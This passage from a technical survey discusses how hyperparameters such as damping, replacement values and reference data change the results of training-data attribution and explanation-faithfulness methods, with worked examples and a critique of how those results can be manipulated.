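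Removing that example takes g/n out of the average gradient, so the weights must move by some amount Δ to bring the gradient back to zero. For a small move, this requires HΔ = g/n, so Δ = H⁻¹g/n. If g′ is the gradient of the loss on the test example, the test loss rises by about g′ᵀH⁻¹g/n. The influence score drops the constant 1/n:

influence = g′ᵀH⁻¹g

A high score means that the training example helped the model on this test example.

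Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind this formula. Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and H may have zero or negative curvature in some directions. Most methods therefore add a positive number λ, called damping or regularisation, to the curvature in every direction:

influence = g′ᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g

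In a direction with curvature h, the formula now divides by h + λ instead of h. This hardly affects steep directions but can greatly reduce scores from flat ones. Suppose a model has two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.001. The test gradient is (1, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 0.1).

| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 90.9 |
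| 0.01 | 1.00 | 9.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

The ranking reverses at λ = 0.1. If the owners of A and B split a payment in proportion to these scores, B's owner would receive 99% with a damping of 0.0001 and 10% with a damping of 1. Users could therefore choose a damping value that gives the answer they want. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the same risk for the choice of attribution method.

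Damping changes what the score measures, because a damped score describes what would happen if the model were retrained with an added penalty for moving away from its original weights. As the damping strength λ grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain gradient product g′ᵀg, which ignores curvature.

However, a damped score can predict the result of retraining better than the undamped score when training stops before reaching the minimum. After T steps of size η, gradient descent has covered only a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ of the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature h. Suppose two models start from the same weights and train for 1,000 steps of size 0.1, one with B and one without. Along the flat direction, they end up only 9.5% as far apart as they would after unlimited training. B's undamped score is 100, but its real effect corresponds to a score of about 9.5, which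 the formula gives at a damping of about 0.0095. The best damping in this example depends on how long the model trained, so a value that suits one training run may not suit another.

### The 2025 study of sensitivity

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* used the LDS to test how much such settings matter. It covers three ways of computing influence functions and three other methods:

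- TracIn, which multiplies training and test gradients at several points during training and ignores curvature.
- TRAK and LoGra, which compress the gradients with random projections before applying a formula like the one above.

The tests used a small network on handwritten digits (MNIST), ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs (CIFAR-2), and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. The researchers varied one or two settings at a time, kept the rest at their defaults, and computed each LDS from 50 retrained models.

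Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. In one case, raising the damping λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS for a version of influence functions that approximates the inverse iteratively, with ten steps by default. More damping also makes the iteration converge faster, so part of the gain may come from a more accurate computation rather than a better choice of λ.

TRAK and LoGra also became more sensitive to damping as the projection dimension, the number of values kept from each gradient, increased. This helps explain why the original work on TRAK found that keeping more values could lower the LDS. With little damping, TRAK did poorly at a dimension of 8,192, but once the researchers tuned the damping, the larger dimension gave better results. TRAK's default damping is zero, so someone who varied only the dimension would have wrongly concluded that increasing it made the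 results worse.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, explain part of this interaction. Without damping, a projection preserves all influence scores only if its dimension is at least the number of directions with non-zero curvature. With damping, the required dimension depends on the effective dimension, which is the sum of h/(h + λ) over all directions, where h is the curvature in a direction and λ is the damping. Directions with curvature much smaller than λ add almost nothing to this sum. In the example with A and B, the effective dimension is 1.9 at a damping of 0.0001 and 0.9 at a damping of 1.

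More damping makes the scores less sensitive to the projection, but it doesn't necessarily make them better. On three small image benchmarks, Hu and colleagues found that an intermediate damping usually gave the highest LDS, even though stronger damping reduced the projection error further. A user who raised the damping until the scores stopped changing could end up with stable but poor predictions. Hu and colleagues recommend first using validation examples and a large projection to choose the damping, then checking how large the projection needs to be.

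For most methods, the number of epochs (passes through the data) the model had trained for before scoring was one of the most influential settings. Users rarely think of it as a setting because they take the finished model. A model from epoch 5 gave the best results on MNIST but poor ones on CIFAR-2, and more training sometimes lowered the LDS. The 2025 study does not explain why.

Copying settings from a published benchmark is unreliable because the best values differed between datasets and models. Tuning them for a new model or dataset requires retraining, which according to the study takes too much compute to be practical. Most of that compute is needed only once per model and dataset, because the same 50 retrained models can be used to test any number of settings. The study reused retrained models from an existing library. For a large language model, however, training even one set of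 50 is usually infeasible.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

The 2025 study also proposes a way to choose λ using only the original model. It replaces H with the Fisher matrix, an average of products of training gradients that has no negative curvature. If hᵢ is the curvature in direction i of this matrix and vᵢ is the test gradient's component in that direction, the method computes

t_k = Σᵢ hᵢvᵢ²/(hᵢ + λ)ᵏ for k = 1, 2 and 3

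ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃)

It averages ξ over a set of test examples and selects the λ for which the average is closest to 0.5.

The indicator ξ is the weighted average of the multipliers 1/(hᵢ + λ) divided by their root mean square. It is close to 1 when the multipliers are nearly equal across directions, as they are with very strong damping, and can be much lower when a few flat directions have far larger multipliers than the rest.

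To justify the method, the researchers replaced the Spearman correlation in the LDS with a Pearson correlation over all possible subsets, which is easier to differentiate. They proved that this version of the LDS rises with λ as long as ξ is below a quantity that depends on the retrained models. The selection method replaces this unknown quantity with 0.5. The researchers also proved that increasing a very small λ helps, under assumptions that they say do not always hold strictly.

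This argument explains why ξ is relevant, but not why 0.5 is the right threshold. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so the LDS may keep rising after ξ passes the unknown quantity. The researchers chose 0.5 because it worked in their experiments. They found that 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, since ξ changes sharply in that range.

More than one damping value can also satisfy the rule. In the example with A and B, ξ is about 0.5 at a damping of 0.002 and again at 0.3. B ranks far above A at the first value, but below A at the second. Real networks have many more directions than this example, and ξ rose steadily with λ in all six of the study's test settings. Still, it is safer to plot the whole curve before relying on the rule.

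Those six settings were logistic regression and a small network on MNIST, each with two projection choices; ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2; and a transformer trained on piano music. The selected λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many cases the LDS was close to the best available. The method also worked for TRAK, although the theory covers only influence functions with the Fisher matrix. The researchers also tried setting λ to a fixed quantile of the curvatures, but no single quantile did well across all the settings. These results are good evidence for the method on small models, but GPT-2 was not among the six settings. The method also selects only the damping, so the user still has to choose the training epoch and the projection dimension.

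### Retraining tests on language models

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, made retraining practical by testing a very short training run. They continued training GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B on 512 passages of text for 16 updates. They then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and compared the changes in loss on 64 new passages with the attribution scores. Each repeat started from the same weights and used deterministic calculations, so random variation could not hide the small effects.

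For a method that follows the optimiser's updates, keeping 8,192 gradient values per layer instead of 512 raised the correlation on all three models but took two to three times as long. With full gradients, the correlation reached 0.845 on GPT-2. These results show that scores can predict the effect of single passages on one particular run, but not that the same settings would work for the long training run that produced the original model.

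Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining data, using GPT-2-type models and up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained a second model on the rest to check that the first had learned the property from those sentences. They then tested whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly, using three approximations of the curvature. The simplest ignores curvature, as very strong damping does in the limit. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and the results varied with the approximation, model size and property.

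Neither study varied the damping in these tests. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1 times the average curvature of each layer in the influence-function methods they tested, and *LoRIF* (2026) uses the same rule for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The 2025 study did not include this rule in its comparison. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) did vary the damping, from 0.005 to 0.1, on small image networks. Across that range, the correlation with retraining results stayed nearly constant for two of its four methods and was less stable for the other two.

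No published study seems to have checked the 0.1 rule on a language model with billions of parameters by comparing attributions at several damping values with the results of retraining. The short runs that Liu and colleagues used would make such a check feasible. Developers could also tune the damping on a smaller model, but the 2025 study gives little reason to expect the best value to carry over to a larger one.

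## Choosing settings by a score that has settings of its own

Developers can tune training-data attribution against retrained models. Attribution maps have no comparable check, so developers can instead choose the settings whose maps get the best faithfulness score. But the score has settings too, and these can determine which map scores best.

### What a deletion test needs

A deletion test replaces pixels in order of attribution. Its usual score is the area under the curve of the model's outputs, and a smaller area is better. The tester must choose the replacement value, how many pixels to replace at each step, the removal order, and when to stop. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) counts at least three settings in faithfulness scores, compared with one or none in most scores that check whether an attribution map falls inside a marked region.

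A two-pixel example shows the effect of the replacement value. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2(1 − x₂), where 0 is black and 1 is white. For the output of 3 at (1, 0), explanation A ranks x₁ first and explanation B ranks x₂ first.

| Replacement | Output after A's first removal | Output after B's first removal | Output after both removals | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
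| Mid-grey | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| White | 3 | 1 | 1 | B |

Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the test cannot measure that pixel's importance. A user who tunes with black replacements will therefore choose A, and one who tunes with white will choose B. If the test replaces both pixels in a single step, the two explanations tie.

The order in which inputs are removed can also change which explanation scores better. Let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.6x₃, explained at (1, 1, 1), with removed inputs set to zero. From most to least important, explanation C ranks the inputs x₃, x₁, x₂, and explanation D ranks them x₁, x₃, x₂. When the most important input is removed first, a good explanation should make the output fall quickly. The outputs after the three removals add up to 2.0 for C and 2.6 for D, so C scores better. When the least important input is removed first, a good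 explanation should keep the output high. The sums are then 2.2 for C and 2.6 for D, so D scores better.

Neither order is wrong, because only x₃ lowers the output when removed alone, but x₁ alone supports more of the output than x₃ alone. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that many disagreements between scores are of this kind. They rewrite eight scores in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the rule for combining the results. A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and a score has to be based on one reading.

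Replacement value and removal order therefore define what the score measures. The number of pixels replaced per step is closer to a precision setting, since smaller steps trace the curve in more detail. But smaller steps also require more runs of the model, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that replacing only a few pixels at a time can produce adversarial effects.

### Searching for a favourable test

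Wickstrøm and colleagues studied how much a researcher could change the result of a comparison of explanation methods by altering only the test. They took settings from common practice, which gave 18 combinations: three step sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blurring), and attributions with or without normalisation. The area depends only on the order of the pixels, so normalisation matters only if it changes that order.

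The tests compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Saliency (a gradient map) and Kernel SHAP. A small network classified handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), and ResNet-18 classified ImageNet photographs. The tests used between 100 and 1,000 images per dataset.

One search, called intra-manipulation, looks for the settings that give a single method its best score, while the other, inter-manipulation, looks for settings that favour one method over its rivals. The table gives the published scores for MNIST, where lower is better. The first two rows differ only in the replacement.

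| Test | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise (starting point) | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blurring | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |
| Search favouring LRP | 37.79 | 46.23 | 50.77 |
| Search favouring Saliency | 51.41 | 41.57 | 49.25 |
| Search favouring Kernel SHAP | 12.07 | 9.72 | 11.53 |

Switching from noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first. On the X-rays, the search could put any of the three methods first, although some wins were narrow. Kernel SHAP, for example, beat Saliency by 19.55 to 19.95, and the study gives no error estimate for these scores. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency stayed first whichever method the search favoured.

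Intra-manipulation produced the largest changes, such as a fall from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on MNIST, but part of this is probably due to a difference in the number of steps. The scores appear to be sums of the outputs over all steps. A digit has 784 pixels, so a test that replaces 28 at a time has 28 steps, and one that replaces 56 at a time has 14. If the lower score came from 14 steps, the average output fell from 0.90 to 0.56, which is a much smaller improvement. The reversals in the table do not have this problem, because all three methods in a row are tested over the same number of steps.

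As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. It ranks the M methods at every combination of settings, from 0 for the best to M − 1 for the worst, divides each rank by M and averages the results. A researcher can then no longer make a method rank first by finding one favourable combination. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, where lower is better.

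These figures are more useful for illustrating the procedure than for ranking the methods. For FashionMNIST, the study reports a rank of 0.33 for LRP with no variation, which would put it second at every setting. But the search favouring Saliency found a setting where LRP came last on that dataset, scoring 43.80, against 37.36 for Kernel SHAP and 31.83 for Saliency.

Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy needs a lot of computation, that someone still has to choose the set of combinations, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Because of this last limitation, a researcher who cannot choose the settings could still manipulate the result by choosing the competing methods. Suppose method A beats method B at two settings and loses at a third, so A has the better average rank. If two methods are added that come last at the first two settings but fall between B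 and A at the third, A's ranks become 0, 0 and 3, where 0 is best. B's ranks stay at 1, 1 and 0, so B now has the better average.

### Testing and repairing the scores

An image with half its pixels replaced is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because it has lost evidence. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined this by including randomly chosen pixels in a comparison of attribution methods, and concluded that both the strangeness of the image and the lost information contribute to the fall.

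Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which trains a new network on the altered images so that they are familiar to it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses a different problem that retraining creates. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test blacks it out. The new network can still answer perfectly, because the blacked-out area shows where the object was. Its accuracy does not fall, so the map gets a bad score.

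Rong and colleagues split the test's outcome into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels, x′ is the altered image, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The tester wants to measure only the first term, the class information left in the remaining pixels. In the example it is 0, but the mask completely reveals the side, which adds 1 bit. If only the removed pixels are black, the mask can be read from the image. The last term is then 0, so it does not cancel that bit, and the total is 1 bit instead of 0.

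Rong and colleagues' fix, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the mask hard to detect by filling each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours. This made rankings from the two removal orders more consistent. It also let them skip retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%.

Greater consistency is a good sign when the inconsistency came from leaked information. But in the model with max(x₁, x₂), the two orders disagree even though no network is retrained and no mask leaks anything, so a test that forced them to agree would hide a real difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a remaining weakness in ROAD. It blurred attribution maps, or spread their highest values to neighbouring pixels, without using the model again. This processing cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAD score in most comparisons. Tuning a method by this score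 could therefore favour smoother maps that are no more faithful.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a way to test the scores themselves. In one example, one faithfulness score ranked the gradient first among three methods and another ranked it last. Without known correct explanations, researchers cannot verify that a score measures faithfulness, but they can check whether it behaves reliably. MetaQuantus checks whether a score stays nearly constant when small changes to the input or the weights leave the predicted class the same, and shifts clearly when larger changes alter the prediction.

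These checks can show that a score is bad, but not that it is good. A score that counts how many pixels a map highlights might pass both, although it measures the map's simplicity. Hedström and colleagues also use MetaQuantus to choose a score's settings, which requires deciding how strong the changes should be.

Later work has broadened the tests without settling which score to use. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues built Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares eight attribution methods across six network designs and four datasets. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) calls for scores that resist manipulation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) returns to retraining because unfamiliar images undermine tests that skip it.

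*DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents, publishes the settings of all its scores. The scores use the same baselines and the same division into features as the explanations. An absent feature therefore means the same thing in both, but the scores cannot detect a badly chosen baseline. On one task, two of the scores barely separated the methods statistically, so tuning by either would have meant choosing largely on noise.

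### Explanations chosen for convenience

Unlike a developer debugging a model, a bank that has refused a loan may have a reason to give a misleading explanation, because the applicant could use the explanation to contest the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) build their argument on this difference in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They argue that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if it is true, but that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output. The provider can therefore choose among many plausible explanations, and nobody can show that the chosen one is wrong.

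The provider of an explanation controls several choices, including the explanation method, its parameters, the shape of the model's decision boundary and the reference data. In one demonstration, SHAP explained a prediction for a member of one population group. Changing the reference data from that group to the whole dataset moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

A provider could exploit this. Suppose a bank's linear model adds 3 to an applicant's risk score for being a woman, and half of all applicants are women. With all applicants as background data, SHAP assigns a female applicant's sex a contribution of 3 · (1 − 0.5) = 1.5, but with only women, the contribution is 3 · (1 − 1) = 0. The bank can then truthfully say that it compared her with similar people, and its explanation will leave out her sex.

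Bordt and colleagues show that such choices are available on simple datasets, but do not show that companies exploit them. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou's *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* also treats the availability of several explanations for one decision as an opportunity for manipulation.

One reply is that the purpose of an explanation can rule out some settings. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that American lenders must send to state their "principal reasons" for refusing credit. They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history. The researchers' example uses a reference with a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, for every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference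 close to the approval threshold, since the notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval.

That argument leaves the bank with fewer options, but still more than one. The official guidance gives two example comparisons, one with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and one with all applicants, and does not require any particular method. Shanklin and colleagues also find that the rules do not specify how to divide an effect between two factors that produce it together.

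Bordt and colleagues propose that an outside examiner test the model directly. Checking whether an explanation matches the model already requires permission to query the model, and an examiner with that permission can look for discrimination without the bank's explanation. This argument is convincing for regulators, but a single applicant usually cannot query the model. An examiner may also find attribution useful for deciding where to look. She could run SHAP herself with background data she chooses, so that the bank no longer controls the settings. Bordt and colleagues could accept this, since their concern is that the examiner, not the provider, should design the test.

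### What the general practices can handle

| Practice | Settings it handles | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix settings in advance | any, against selective reporting | conceals how sensitive the result is |
| Raise a setting until results converge | precision settings | computation |
| Average over values | seeds of sampling methods | one run per value |
| Tune automatically | defining settings, if the target is sound | many runs, plus separate test data |
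| Report a full sweep | all kinds | one run per combination |

Fixing settings in advance protects readers only if the analyst has not already seen the results. If a bank tries ten backgrounds in private and then announces the eleventh run as its official one, it has not fixed its settings in advance. In a dispute, it would be safer for a regulator or another outsider to choose the settings, or at least to record them before the model is used.

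Runs compared to check convergence should use independent seeds. If a larger run reuses the samples from a smaller one, the two can agree closely while sharing most of their error. The user can stop adding samples when the conclusion, such as which feature ranks first, is the same in nearly all of the runs.

For a sampling method, averaging ten runs is much like making one run with ten times the samples, and the separate runs also show how much the results vary. Averaging over a defining setting, as SpectralLens does with noise widths, creates a new quantity that depends on the range and the weights. This can be reasonable if the user wants the average itself, but it does not show which of the original settings was right.

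The usefulness of automated tuning depends on the target it optimises. Retraining the model provides a strong target for training-data attribution, and planted features with a known role can serve for other methods. OptiLIME chooses the kernel width to meet a minimum quality of fit, so the user has to choose that minimum instead. Tuning for stability alone would favour a method that always highlights the centre of the picture, because its output never changes.

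*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) is an extreme case of tuning, as it directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. The resulting explanation is meant to score as well as possible on one deletion test, which is a clear goal if the user also states the replacement value. Because earlier work had found such scores sensitive to their settings, the study evaluates its results with two kinds of replacement. Anyone who tunes by a faithfulness score can likewise tune with one replacement and test with another, on new images. In the two-pixel example, tuning with black selects A, and testing with white exposes the problem.

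### What a reported sweep looks like

A sweep runs the explanation at every combination of reasonable settings and reports all the results. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues' study, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score (the log-odds of default) by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments raise the score by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5.

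The table adds two sources of variation, the rule for crediting a joint effect and the choice of reference. The rule can split the effect by Shapley values, credit it to each factor whose correction would remove it, or credit it only to a factor that produces it alone. The reference can be a highly favourable profile or a borderline approved one. Suppose borderline approved applicants also have many inquiries, so inquiries account for only 0.5 against that reference, and the other effects stay the same.

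| Reference | Treatment of joint effects | History | Credit use | Missed payments | Inquiries | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | split | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | payments, inquiries |
| Favourable | correct one factor | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | history, credit use |
| Favourable | add one factor | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | payments, inquiries |
| Borderline | split | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | payments, then a tie |
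| Borderline | correct one factor | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | history, credit use |
| Borderline | add one factor | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | payments, inquiries |

In all six rows, missed payments raised the score by 3 and mattered more than inquiries. Missed payments were the main reason in four rows, and inquiries mattered more than credit history in three. A lender that published only the first row could name inquiries as a principal reason, and the applicant would not learn that correcting an error in her credit history could lower her score by 4.

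If the applicant asks a narrower question, such as which single correction would help most, only the two "correct one factor" rows are relevant, and history and credit use come first in both. The lender should state that question before running the sweep, so that it can't choose a question to fit the answer. Correcting one factor at a time also has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, both get a score of 0.

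Sweeps of faithfulness scores should keep the results for each setting together. Wickstrøm and colleagues plot the spread of each method's scores over all combinations of settings, and the spreads overlap heavily. The plot cannot show whether the order of the methods changes, because all the scores might rise and fall together. The MNIST table above shows that the order does change, since Saliency beats Kernel SHAP in all five rows but beats LRP in only three. However, those rows are a small and deliberately chosen part of the full set, and the reported mean ranks (0.37 for Kernel SHAP and 0.41 for Saliency) imply that Kernel SHAP beats Saliency at some of the other settings.

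The number of runs in a sweep multiplies with each added setting, so the 18 combinations in that study would become 54 with one more three-valued setting. Varying one setting at a time takes fewer runs, but it can miss combinations that matter, as it would have with TRAK's damping and projection dimension. The tester can also reduce the number of runs by first raising the precision settings to a sufficient level and holding them there, then using the remaining runs for several seeds and for the defining settings that the question leaves open.
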